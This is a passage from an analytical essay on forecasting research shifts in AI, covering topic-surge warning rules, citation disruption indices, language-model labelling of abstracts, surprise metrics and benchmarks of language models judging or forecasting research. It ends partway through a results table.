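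Khanbayov and Kurban set the numerical thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. They counted a topic as having surged if its paper count in any year from 2023 to 2025 was at least three times its 2022 count.

| | Surged | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
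| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Precision was 27% (19 of 71) and recall was 63% (19 of 30). The base rate was 13.5% (30 of 223), so the chance of a surge was twice the base rate with a flag and about half the base rate, 7%, without one.

The likelihood ratio describes the strength of a warning sign without the base rate. It is the share of surging topics that had the sign divided by the share of other topics that had it:

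(19/30) ÷ (52/193) = 0.633 ÷ 0.269 ≈ 2.35

Multiplying the odds before the warning by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds of a surge were 30 to 193, or 0.155. Multiplying by 2.35 gives 0.365, which corresponds to the precision of 27%. If the sign works equally well where only 5% of topics surge, its precision there will be 11%, and where only 1% surge, it will be 2.3%. For comparison, a sign that catches 80% of surges and raises a false alarm for 6% of other topics has a ratio of about 13.

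The false alarms were mostly topics that grew fast in 2022 and then levelled off, such as contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones. The 11 misses included interpretability and generative models, which grew more than fourfold but failed the recency criterion because they had appeared in the data before 2020. Because the rule detects only new topic names, it misses old topics that revive.

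The figures are rough because there were so few surges. If the 223 topics were independent, the 95% interval for the precision would run from about 18% to 38%. Khanbayov and Kurban compare the rule only with the base rate, so a simpler rule, such as flagging the topics that grew fastest in 2022, might do as well.

### Three times as many papers in a larger field

Khanbayov and Kurban's relative threshold does not keep the growth of the field out of the result, although they write that it does, because they compare raw counts. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, or 2.27 times as many. A topic that went from 20 papers to 60 over that period tripled, but its share of all papers rose only from 0.23% to 0.30%, a gain of about a third. It would have needed about 45 papers in 2025 just to keep the same share.

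Topics that peaked early also had to gain more share to triple their counts. The field had grown by only 39% in 2023, so a topic that tripled its count that year had to more than double its share. Many of the 30 surges could therefore be modest gains in share late in the period. Federated learning, which trains one model on data that stay with their owners, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count and so counts as a false alarm. If it peaked in 2025, its share rose by about 10%, not far from the rise of a third that would have made it a hit.

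A rule based on shares would have identified fewer surges, lowering the base rate. Precision would probably have fallen too, unless the criteria are better at finding large surges than small ones, which the published figures don't show.

Hindsight also affected the design. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword until 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. Papers on diffusion models increased from 128 to 2,101 over the same three years. Khanbayov and Kurban did not use data from these years to set the thresholds, but they chose what to measure after studying surges that happened mostly in the test period. They acknowledge that the criteria's perfect agreement with the historical cases is not a measure of success.

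Removing the motivating cases from the test would show how much their inclusion matters. The popularity ranking lists the singular and plural forms of "large language model" as separate topics, and does the same for "diffusion model". If all four labels were in the test and among the 19 hits, removing them would lower the precision to 15 in 67, or 22%, against a base rate of 12%. The flag would still be informative, though a little less so.

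Gaussian splatting, another of the five cases, could not have been in the test because it emerged at CVPR in 2024 and the test covers only topics with ten papers in 2022. Anyone using the rule in 2022 would have missed it, but the 63% recall does not count it as a miss. Recall for everything that surged by 2025 is therefore lower than 63%.

### Topics flagged for 2026 to 2028

The criteria flag 126 topics in the 2025 data. If the precision of 27% held, about 34 of them would surge by 2028. Khanbayov and Kurban highlight the fastest-growing topics and say what they expect of several. The table compares these expectations with the results available from the 2026 conferences.

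| Topic | Papers in 2024 → 2025 | Expectation | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 → 216 | 500 or more a year by 2026–27 | Not among ICLR's eight most common keywords |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 → 97 | A top-ten topic by 2026 | Not among ICLR's eight most common keywords |
| Agents | 12 → 51 | Surge in 2026–27 | No comparable count |
| World models | 10 → 40 | Surge in 2025–26 | No comparable count |
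| State space models | 11 → 42 | Surge by 2026–27 if they work on long and mixed inputs | 1.2% of CVPR papers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 → 100 | 300–500 a year by 2027 | No comparable count |
| Multimodal language models | 12 → 67 | A topic to monitor | "Multimodal" in 21% of CVPR papers, up from 10% in 2024 |

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model look up documents before it answers. World models predict how an environment will change. State space models are an alternative to the Transformer that handles long inputs with less computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the procedures inside a network.

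The ICLR evidence comes from Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*. Five of its eight most common keywords are spellings of "large language model", two are "reinforcement learning" with and without capitals, and one is "benchmark". This is weak evidence against the two forecasts, because a topic spelled in several ways can miss the list. *Reflections on ICLR 2026* (2026), by the trading firm IMC, leans toward supporting the forecasts. It describes more work on reasoning, agents and the inner workings of models than the year before, but this is an impression and the report gives no counts.

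The CVPR figures are more useful because they are shares of papers. *The Map of CVPR 2026* (2026) counts the papers that mention an idea in their title or abstract. It describes state space models as still niche, while 11% of papers mention the Transformer by name. This counts against the forecast, although the forecast period runs until 2028. The share of papers mentioning "multimodal" has doubled since 2024, but this is harder to interpret because part of the increase may have come before Khanbayov and Kurban made their forecast in 2025.

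The largest jump on that map was in reinforcement learning, which the criteria could not flag because it is too old for the recency criterion and too large for the size criterion. Its share of main-track papers stayed near 1% through 2025 and reached 6.6% in 2026, as vision researchers took up the training methods used for language models. Khanbayov and Kurban use reinforcement learning as their example of smooth growth, and its growth may still look smooth across all five conferences, even though it changed abruptly at one of them in a year.

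The 2028 check will be easy to pass because the conferences are growing. *ICML 2026 Review* (Xu, 2026) gives 6,352 accepted papers for ICML, CVPR (2026) reports 4,089, and Paper Copilot counts 5,343 for ICLR. Together, that is 58% more than the same three conferences accepted in 2025. If all five conferences grew at this rate for three years, they would accept about four times as many papers in 2028 as in 2025, and any topic that just kept its share would count as a surge. Reasoning would pass 500 papers in 2027 without gaining any share. The forecast for mechanistic interpretability requires more than that, since keeping its share would bring the topic to only about 250 papers that year.

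Some of this growth reflects decisions by the organizers. Submissions to CVPR rose 24% in 2026, but accepted papers rose 43%, so the conference accepted a larger proportion of submissions. A fair check in 2028 would compare each topic's share of papers, and would use all 126 flagged topics instead of the few with memorable names.

### The citation index and its delay

A forecaster who does not trust paper counts can turn to citations, which show what later researchers used. The best-known measure of a shift in citations is the consolidation–disruption index, or CD index. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised it for patents, and others later applied it to papers. For a given paper, it sorts the later works into three groups. Some, n₁, cite the paper and none of its references. Others, n₂, cite the paper together with its references. The rest, n₃, cite only the references. Then

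CD = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

The index is close to 1 if later works cite the paper in place of its predecessors, and close to −1 if they cite it alongside them. If 20 later works cite only the paper, 10 cite both it and its predecessors, and 970 cite only the predecessors, the index is (20 − 10)/1000, or 0.01. Leaving out the 970 raises it to 10/30, or 0.33. A paper that builds on famous work will tend to score near zero whatever it achieves, because many later works cite only its predecessors.

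The usual version, CD₅, counts citations over a paper's first five years. The Transformer paper came out in the second quarter of 2017, so nobody could calculate its CD₅ until the second quarter of 2022. By then Transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language research.

Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) found in *Citations Are Late* that the index has another weakness besides its delay. They calculated CD₅ for each year's most-cited language-processing papers, along with a version without n₃ and a ready-made index from a public database. All three stayed near zero throughout the shift to Transformers. The paper that introduced attention scored +0.10, and BERT, a widely used language model based on the Transformer, scored −0.06. The Transformer paper had no usable score because the database splits its citations between several records.

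*A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026) raises a related objection, that citations follow attention and credit and do not by themselves show how scientific language reorganizes. Its method compares a paper's language with that of its references and of the papers that cite it, so the method also cannot be applied until citing papers appear.

### Labelling what abstracts assume

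Ustyuzhanin and colleagues wanted a signal available on the day a paper comes out. They took 39,116 language-processing preprints from 2013 to 2022 and used keywords to pick out 23,567 on sequence modelling, where the shift happened, and 7,367 on topics that do not depend on the choice of network. The keyword filter had wrongly included about 28% of the papers in a hand-checked sample.

A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then read each title and abstract and recorded four things:

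- which family of network the paper uses
- whether its method assumes the established approach, here recurrence
- whether it disputes that approach
- whether it reports limitations of that approach

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues instructed the model to use no outside knowledge and to quote the words that supported each judgement. These instructions matter because the model was trained after the shift, on data that included the outcome. The team checked 38 positive labels and found support for all of them in the abstracts. They admit that the model may still give extra weight to wording that only looks significant in hindsight.

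For each quarter they calculated the share of papers that assume the established approach, the share that dispute it and the share that report limitations. A fourth figure measured how much the mix of network families had changed since the previous quarter. They smoothed each figure over two quarters. A signal counts as detected when it exceeds

μ + 2σ

for two quarters in a row, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over an initial baseline period. They fixed the thresholds and the control topic before running the detection.

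To check the labels, two people independently read about 100 language-processing abstracts without seeing the model's answers. Among papers both considered relevant, they agreed 92% of the time on whether the method relied on recurrence. Their kappa was 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.55 when the comparison also included whether a paper was relevant. A panel of models matched the settled human labels on 88% of relevant papers and 74% of all papers.

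So the labels are reasonably reliable, at least for language processing, since the human check did not cover vision. How well the signals forecast a shift also depends on when they moved and in which direction.

### Twenty-five quarters and five

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues applied the method to both well-known shifts. For vision, they used 35,265 preprints from 2010 to 2019 and treated hand-designed features as the established approach. They report the method's lead over the first date on which CD₅ could be calculated. The table lists this separately from the lead over the breakthrough itself.

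| Shift | Signal | Detected | Lead over CD₅ | Lead over the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, 2017 Q2 | Share assuming recurrence | 2016 Q1 | 25 quarters | 5 quarters early |
| Deep networks in vision, 2012 Q4 | Share disputing hand-designed features | 2013 Q1 | 19 quarters | 1 quarter late |
| Deep networks in vision, 2012 Q4 | Change in the mix of networks | 2014 Q1 | 15 quarters | 5 quarters late |
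| Deep networks in vision, 2012 Q4 | Share reporting limitations | 2014 Q2 | 14 quarters | 6 quarters late |

The two leads always differ by 20 quarters because the index has a five-year window built in. A forecaster could have had a 20-quarter lead over CD₅ by reading the Transformer paper on the day it appeared. The longer lead is also measured against an index that showed nothing when it became available. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the lead over CD₅ as one of observability.

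The lead in vision is negative, so the method detected that shift after it had happened. If the shift is dated to 30 September 2012, when the ImageNet result came out, the first signal was two quarters late. The vision signals do seem to reflect a real change in the field, because the dispute signal did not appear in the control papers until 19 quarters later. By then deep learning had spread so widely that even papers on data sets and classical geometry were disputing the old features. The signal for reported limitations, however, appeared in the control papers after just four quarters.

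The five-quarter lead in language processing is shorter in practice because the rule needs two quarters above the threshold. If the first quarter of 2016 was the earlier of the two, nobody could have announced the detection before the end of June 2016, about a year before the Transformer paper.

No signal worked for both shifts. In language processing, only the share assuming recurrence crossed its threshold. In vision, that share fell, and the other three signals crossed theirs. Someone who set up this monitor in advance would not have known which signal to trust. Watching more signals also makes it more likely that one will cross its threshold by chance.

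### More papers assuming recurrence

The only early signal was a rise in the share of papers that assume recurrence, from a baseline average of about 0.20 to 0.62 in the first quarter of 2016. The share then collapsed. The detection rule looks for unusually high values, so it fired because the established approach was becoming more popular.

The early papers that did not use recurrence were mostly about statistical models and word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). Recurrent networks were replacing these methods, and their share peaked at 43% in 2016. The signal therefore seems to reflect the success of recurrent networks over earlier methods. A reader who saw these figures in mid-2016 would more naturally have concluded that recurrence was the direction to work in. The decline was not yet visible either, since the share in the second quarter of 2016 was between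 0.48 and 0.62, which overlaps with the previous quarter's range.

The detection date may come from the study's design. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues repeated the detection with 108 combinations of settings. It succeeded in 74% of them, always between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. The baselines they tried end in late 2014, mid-2015 and late 2015, so the earliest and latest detections fall in the first quarter in which the rule could fire with the shortest and longest baselines, respectively. The share seems to have been high already each time the rule could first fire. With the shortest baseline, the lead over the Transformer would be nine quarters, even though the field's history would be the same.

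A peak in a method's share of papers can be recognized only afterwards. One could still argue that a method assumed in most of a field's papers will eventually lose share, because many researchers meet its weaknesses at the same time and a better replacement has a large audience. A share near its ceiling also has more room to fall than to rise. Neither reason helps predict when the fall will start.

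It also predicts falls that have not happened. The Transformer's share of the same literature rose from zero to 47% by 2022. A rule based on papers that assume Transformers would very probably have predicted a fall by then, but *The Map of CVPR 2026* still describes the Transformer as the default, at least in vision. Together with the falling share in the vision case, that leaves one apparent success, one case where the pattern did not appear and one probable false alarm. A real test would need many methods that became dominant, including those that stayed dominant for a decade.

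Labelling assumptions still has an advantage over counting keywords, because the forecaster has to name only the established approach, which is compatible with Popper's argument about future knowledge. In 2015, a forecaster could have told a program to watch for papers that assume recurrence, but could not have known to search for the word "Transformer".

The words that identify a kind of paper also change quickly. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues trained a keyword model to recognize papers that depart from recurrence, using papers up to 2017, and tested it on papers from 2019 onwards. There was a drop from 0.91 to 0.71 in the chance that the model ranks a random paper that departs from recurrence above one that doesn't. About 97% of the most predictive words were different in the later period. A research judge that has learned which words go with success may lose its skill in the same way.

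### From popularity to payoff

The test by Khanbayov and Kurban uses the highest annual count, so it counts a surge as a success even if it does not last. NeRF, one of their five model cases, shows how fast a topic can fade. In 2024, 5.2% of CVPR's main-track papers mentioned NeRF or radiance fields, and 2.0% mentioned Gaussian splatting. In 2025 the figures were 2.5% and 6.5%, and in 2026 NeRF's share fell to 1.1%. A student who took up NeRF because of its surge in 2023 could have finished a three-year thesis after most of the field had moved to other topics.

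The shift from NeRF to splatting probably reflected a change in payoff, since researchers had both methods available and most chose the newer one. A surge in papers can therefore be evidence of such a change, but it comes late. Khanbayov and Kurban credit a 2020 paper with starting the rise of diffusion models, but the count reached 128 papers only in 2022. A judge who waited for the count learned of the change about two years later than one who recognized the importance of the 2020 paper.

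Popularity can be a sign that a topic has a high payoff, but it can also reduce the payoff per paper. Suppose that a topic yields ten important results a year, however many people work on it. With 20 papers, half of them contain one, but with 200 papers, only one in twenty does. If newcomers bring better tools and data, the number of results grows too, so the payoff per paper could rise or fall. Paper counts don't show which is happening, so a forecaster would need some measure of results per paper. Khanbayov and Kurban note that their counts don't even take citations into account.

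Abstracts are a more direct sign of payoff than topic counts, because authors sometimes say in them where a method fails. *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* summarizes Thomas Kuhn's classic account, in which anomalies accumulate, confidence in the established framework erodes, and a crisis follows, from which a new framework gradually emerges. If so, reports of limitations should become more common before a shift. In language processing they did become more common but never crossed the threshold, and in vision they crossed it six quarters after the breakthrough. Neither field seems to have gone through a publicly stated crisis before its shift, although two cases and a coarse threshold are not enough to rule one out.

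Authors may also be reluctant to criticize in print. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, classified 573,126 links between papers in language processing, machine learning and vision. Only 1.5% were disputes, while in 33.2% one paper addressed a limitation that the other had acknowledged. If researchers mostly improve on earlier work without attacking it, there will be few disputes to count until a replacement exists. That may be why the vision papers began to dispute hand-designed features in early 2013, when deep networks had just become available as a better alternative.

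## Surprising results and single preprints

Topic counts and labelled abstracts can show a shift only after many papers have appeared, but a judge can read a surprising preprint on the day it is posted. This could give a long lead time if the judge can distinguish the few preprints that start a shift from the many that only look odd.

Some results are surprising because they break a trend, such as a sudden large gain on a benchmark. Analysts can measure such a break in standard deviations from the trend, but a field with many results will produce some large ones by chance. If 20,000 results a year scatter normally around their trends, about 27 will lie more than three standard deviations above them. Other results are surprising because they contradict theory. In September 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and months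 later they found a loose cable in their timing system. Analysts have no standard measure of how badly a result conflicts with theory. A paper can also be surprising because it combines fields that are rarely combined, which researchers have measured across millions of papers.

### Unusual references and keywords

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, used the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. For every pair of works that a paper cites together, they noted the two journals. They counted how often each journal pair occurred that year and compared the count with networks in which a computer had shuffled the citations:

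z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

If shuffling produces a pair 100 times on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the real papers contain it 60 times, z is −4 and the pair is unusual. Each paper has many pairs, so the median z shows how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th percentile shows whether it includes some unusual pairs. The table gives the number of hits per 100 papers from 1990 to 2000, where a hit is a paper in the top 5% by citations over eight years.

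| | Some unusual pairs (10th percentile below 0) | No such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half of papers | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional half | 5.33 | 2.05 |

A paper that is unconventional overall and has some very unusual pairs does hardly better than the base rate of 5 percent. The best group has a few odd pairs in an otherwise very conventional reference list, so a judge who simply looked for the strangest papers would gain little.

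Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured surprise against a forecast. Their model learns from earlier years which keywords, or which cited journals, tend to occur together. It gives a combination h the expected frequency

λ(h) = Σ_d Π_i θ(i,d) × Π_i r(i)

θ(i,d) is the share of keyword i that belongs to field d, and r(i) is the keyword's popularity. For example, suppose there are two fields and three equally popular keywords, and that A belongs 90% to the first field, B 80% and C 10%. The combination of A and B scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while A and C score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so a paper that combines A and C is more surprising.

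Shi and Evans applied this to about 10 million biomedical papers published up to 2000 and counted the top 10% by citations in each year as hits. Papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as random papers to be hits, and those with the most surprising journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising on both measures were hits.

That result is strong, but it covers only papers that had passed peer review. Shi and Evans expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on the scepticism that novel work meets in peer review, which a new preprint has not yet faced. Surprise also can't be computed for a new concept, because the concept has no history. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* raises this problem for its own forecasts, which use only concepts that occur at least nine times in the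 literature.

A highly cited paper also doesn't necessarily mark a shift in research payoffs. *Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts* reports that the most-cited papers in computer science and physics tend to be less disruptive, especially among papers published since 1996. Shi and Evans found that Nobel-winning papers had surprising keywords but drew on less surprising combinations of journals than the average paper. Someone looking only for papers that combined distant fields would have missed many of them.

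### From a striking result to a probability

No study appears to have measured how often an anomalous preprint precedes a shift, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose that 0.5% of such preprints do, and that further evidence, such as a convincing replication, turns up for 80% of these and 4% of the rest, making it 20 times as likely for the first group. Of 10,000 anomalous preprints, 50 would precede a shift, and 40 of those would have the further evidence. So would 398 of the other 9,950. The chance that a preprint with this evidence precedes a shift would therefore be 40 in 438, or about 9%.

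A likelihood ratio of 20 changes the odds from 1 to 199 to 20 to 199. The published measures of surprise have lower ratios. The ratio for citation hits is about 1.9 for the best group in the table and about 9 for the most surprising papers in Shi and Evans's data. If these ratios also held for shifts, they would raise the chance of a shift from 0.5% to about 0.9% and 4.3%, respectively.

Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise the probability to 67%, but signs from the same paper often overlap. If surprising keywords and surprising journals were independent evidence, Shi and Evans's separate figures for each would imply that about 60% of papers with both are hits, but they found somewhat less than 50%. A replication by another laboratory is more likely to be independent, though waiting for one leaves less warning time.

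### Papers recognized decades later

Some important papers show no sign of their importance for many years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues searched 22 million papers for this pattern in *Defining and identifying sleeping beauties in science* (2015). To calculate a paper's "beauty coefficient", they draw a straight line from its citation count in its publication year to its count in its peak year. For each year up to the peak, they take the gap between the line and the actual count, divide it by the count (or by 1 if the count is zero), and add the results. A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10 has a line that rises by 2 a year, so its coefficient is 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations rise by the same amount each year scores 0.

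The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete scores 2,258. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) explains that it lay dormant for half a century, until experimenters could test its claims. A judge who recognized its importance in 1935 would have known very early but could have done little with the knowledge. Progress in the experiments would have been the better signal, and a judge could have followed it separately from the paper.

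Ke and colleagues found that delayed recognition varies continuously, with no clear line between dormant and normal papers. They also found no way to predict when interest would return, according to IUB Newsroom, Indiana University's news service. Pacific Standard's *The Sleeping Beauties of Science* reports that papers with longer, stronger delays in recognition more often drew citations from outside their original field, so a judge who reads only one field may also miss the revival.

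van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of 'Sleeping Beauty' publications in medical research*, studied medical papers that patents cite and found that the longer a paper goes unrecognized, the less likely it is to be recognized later, with the probability falling rapidly. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* identifies seven late-recognized papers, or about 5%, among 133 key papers behind Nobel prizes. These seven went unrecognized for nearly 20 years on average. Early signs can therefore miss some major discoveries, but late recognition seems to account for only a small part of them.

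### When two teams find the same thing

If several teams reach a result independently, the knowledge it required was probably already in place, and in that sense the result was due. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, looked for such cases in citation records. The CD index, a measure of disruptiveness, is unreliable for these cases because co-discoverers cite each other. In 1964 Englert and Brout, and separately Higgs, proposed the same explanation of how elementary particles get their mass, but Englert and Brout's paper scores 0.15 and Higgs's scores −0.27.

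Kim and colleagues give each paper two vectors, computed from random walks through the citation network. The future vector f summarizes the work that follows from the paper, and the past vector p the work it builds on. Their measure of disruption is

1 − cos(f, p)

The measure is large when later work turns away from the paper's sources, and it is 0.96 for both 1964 papers. Two papers with nearly the same future vector have steered later research in the same direction, which makes them candidates for a simultaneous discovery. The search produced 18,417 candidate pairs. Kim and colleagues checked 80 highly cited pairs by hand and confirmed 64 (80%) as simultaneous discoveries.

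The future vector depends on later citations, so this method detects a breakthrough after the fact. Readers could notice twin preprints within weeks, however. Suppose that, on average, teams independently reach a result three times a year if it is due and once every two years if it is not. If these discoveries arrive at random and one team has already succeeded this year, the chance that another has too is 84% if the result is due and 23% if it is not. A second independent paper therefore multiplies the odds that the result was due by about 3.7. It is weaker evidence that the result is important, since many teams can also reach a minor result at about the same time.

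### Spending more computation on the answer

Training compute is the computation used to build a model, and answering compute is what the model uses on each question, for example to draft several answers and pick the best. Until 2024, most of the effort to improve language models went into training. A small-scale case for using more answering compute had been public since April 2021.

That month Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, reported experiments with Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their sides of a board. He trained about 200 programs with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. The training took about 500 hours on graphics cards. His main finding was that results on small boards predict results on larger ones. He also varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions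 and found that, at the same playing strength, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more compute during play.

Using less compute for training and more for each answer can lower the total. Suppose training takes 1,000,000 units of compute and each answer takes 1. Cutting training to 100,000 units and raising each answer to 15 saves 900,000 units on training but adds 14 to each answer. The smaller program uses less compute in total for anyone who needs fewer than about 64,000 answers.

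Jones writes that the result surprised him because he had thought answering compute was much cheaper than training compute. But a measure of novelty would probably not have singled out his paper, because the trade-off fills only one short section and the last sentence of the abstract. The rest concerns board games and scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. The paper also didn't show that the trade-off would hold for language. A Hex program can play a game out by exact rules to see who wins, while a program that answers questions in words often has no such check.

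Two papers from October 2022 reused his data. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* found that its formula extrapolated the answering-compute curve accurately. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* used the data to compare how fast different games improve with training compute. Both papers studied curves, and readers would have had to draw the conclusion about language models themselves.

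Evidence on language models came in the summer of 2024. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) credits Brown and colleagues with finding that performance grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same gain. It credits Snell and colleagues with working out how to divide the compute used for answering between repeated attempts and self-correction.

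In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The company must have concluded earlier that this approach was worth pursuing, but outsiders could not tell when. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind that anyone could download. By July 2026, the deep learning theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) included the question of how to split a fixed budget between a stronger model and more computation per answer.

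Jones's preprint appeared 41 months before o1, while the 2024 results appeared only weeks before it. A team that began a six-month project because of the 2024 results would have finished after R1 was released. Starting in 2021 would have left enough time, but the team would have had to rely on results from a board game.

Other preprints that looked equally striking had little lasting effect. In July 2023 a Korean group claimed that a material called LK-99 conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, but within weeks other laboratories had attributed the apparent signs of superconductivity to impurities. Capsule networks also looked promising but did not replace ordinary convolution, though poor software may be part of the reason. Replacing the assumed 0.5% with a measurement would require a list of the preprints that looked as striking as Jones's when they appeared, regardless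 of what happened to them later.

### Ranking preprints by their authors

Some tools avoid judging the result and look at who wrote the paper. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, describe one from the Chinese company Ant Group. It scores how well a preprint fits the reader's topics and multiplies the score by a factor for its strongest recognized author:

M = 1 + 1.25 × (1 − exp(−C/8))

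C is the author's credit, based mainly on published rankings of researchers. An unknown author has C = 0, which gives a factor of 1, and a top author in a leading role has C = 12.5, which gives a factor of 1.99. If nothing else differs, a preprint by the top author with a topic score of 50 therefore ranks above one by an unknown author with a score of 90. The tool requires a matching affiliation or a shared co-author so that credit does not go to someone with the same name.

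Chen and colleagues chose their test procedure before they looked at the outcomes of 10,386 preprints from September and October 2026. Of the 301 with a recognized author, 22.6% reached the top tenth of their month by early citations, against 11.5% of comparable preprints without one. The ratio between these rates was still 1.83 when they counted only citations from other authors at other institutions, so self-citation does not explain the gap. Fame might explain it, since well-known names attract readers.

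The test was careful, but early citations are a weak measure of importance. Chen and colleagues counted citations on 22 November 2026, when 80% of the October preprints had none, so a single citation put a preprint ahead of most others. Recognized authors had no clear advantage in acceptance at top venues. The gain also shrank when Chen and colleagues ranked the preprints by the whole score. In these two months, the hit rate in the top tenth of each list was only 1.1 percentage points higher than in a list sorted by topic fit (95% interval −0.2 to 2.4). The company that built the tool also ran the test.

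Low recall is the larger problem for anyone who wants to catch a shift, because 722 of the 790 hits (91.4%) had no recognized author. Even if a recognized author doubled the chance of a shift, as it doubled the chance of a citation hit, the chance would rise only from 0.5% to 1%. CNetS, the research centre where Ke and colleagues worked, notes that a premature topic can go unnoticed even when established scientists introduce it.

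Jones's paper would probably have ranked low in such a tool, which lowers the score of single authors it cannot verify. Jones was the only author and gave a personal email address instead of an institution. The acknowledgements were more informative, crediting the idea for the trade-off experiment to Jared Kaplan, lead author on a 2020 study of scaling laws for language models.

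## How well language models and forecasters anticipate research

Language models can take into account what a preprint proposes, which a ranking by author ignores. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well these models anticipate research. Some ask the model to choose between two ideas, some forecast which topics will grow, and some ask the model to describe research that nobody has published yet. They compare the answers with what researchers did later, which is informative only if the model had no access to those later results.

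### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a forecaster has information from after the forecast origin. Language models are prone to it because their training text covers much of the web. A model whose training text runs to mid-2025 may have learned from a March 2025 paper and from comments on its success. Leaving recent papers out of the prompt does not undo that training.

A judge that remembers some of the outcomes can seem better at forecasting than it is. Suppose it picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time when it has to forecast, but remembers the outcome for 30% of the pairs. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60%, or 72%, and nobody could tell from that score alone how much came from forecasting.

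Testing a model only on items newer than the model helps keep its training data from containing the answers. Wen, Si and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1. Tong and colleagues' later test pairs came from 2025, and some of the models they trained as citation judges were released that year. They therefore repeated that test using only papers that appeared after each model's release, and the gains from training persisted.

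Other studies freeze the literature that the model can search. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, but acknowledge that the model may still have seen the target papers during training. They recommend recording forecasts before those papers appear, which would rule out this kind of leakage.

### Choosing between two ideas

On the 904 pairs from 2025, training raised the best citation judge's score from 71.7% to 83.1%. Tong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%.

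Training added 13.0 points on the main test, where the papers date from the training years. For seven of the eight trained models, the gain was smaller on the 2025 pairs. The best judge's accuracy held steady partly because its untrained version did slightly better on the 2025 pairs than on the main test. The benefit of training seems to fade slightly on newer papers, though the 2025 papers also had less time to collect citations, which may have made the labels noisier.

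Without special training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test, close to the best judge's 82.7%, and it was ahead in computer science, with 87.5% against 83.5%. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage here, since its training text could include those papers and signs of their success. On the 2025 pairs, Tong and colleagues compare the judges only with the judges' own untrained versions, so that test does not show whether a current general-purpose model would do as well.

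The judge also predicted which of two papers had better peer-review scores (88.5%) and which had attracted more attention online (86.3%). Training on citations therefore seems to teach a model what appeals to other researchers, which indicates popularity more than payoffs.

Mule and colleagues trained their model on benchmark results, which are closer to payoffs. On test pairs from the same years as the training pairs, it scored 77.1%, GPT-5 scored 61.1%, and the untrained version scored 25.3% when it reasoned before answering. On the 705 newer pairs from other fields, however, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The best of the related models, which also learned to explain their choices, scored 49.1%.

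The 16-point lead disappeared, or shrank to 3 points for the best variant. The pairs differed from the training data in both field and date, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the passage of time. The trained models did better on the test set that Wen, Si and colleagues had built independently, where one scored 67.5%, against 51.4% for an untrained GPT-4.1 with a paper search tool.

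Mule and colleagues also checked whether their models relied on shortcuts. On the easiest pairs, most of the trained models did better when the newer idea was the winner. One variant's stated reason for a choice was that the idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Preferring newer ideas is reasonable when methods improve steadily, but it can't identify which of a year's new ideas will start a shift.

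### Forecasting which topics will grow

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains seven forecasting tasks built from about 98,000 papers on artificial intelligence. One task is to use papers from October 2023 to September 2024 to predict how much the share of papers on each of 202 topics will change over the following year. Because the task uses shares, growth of the whole field does not create false surges, as it can in warnings based on raw publication counts.

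They score the forecasts by their correlation with the actual changes and by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average change)

R² is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that give every topic the average change. Forecasts can correlate strongly with the actual changes and still be badly wrong about their sizes. If three topics change by +1, 0 and −1 points and the forecasts are +4, 0 and −4, the correlation is 1, but R² is 1 − 18/2, or −8.

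| Method | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
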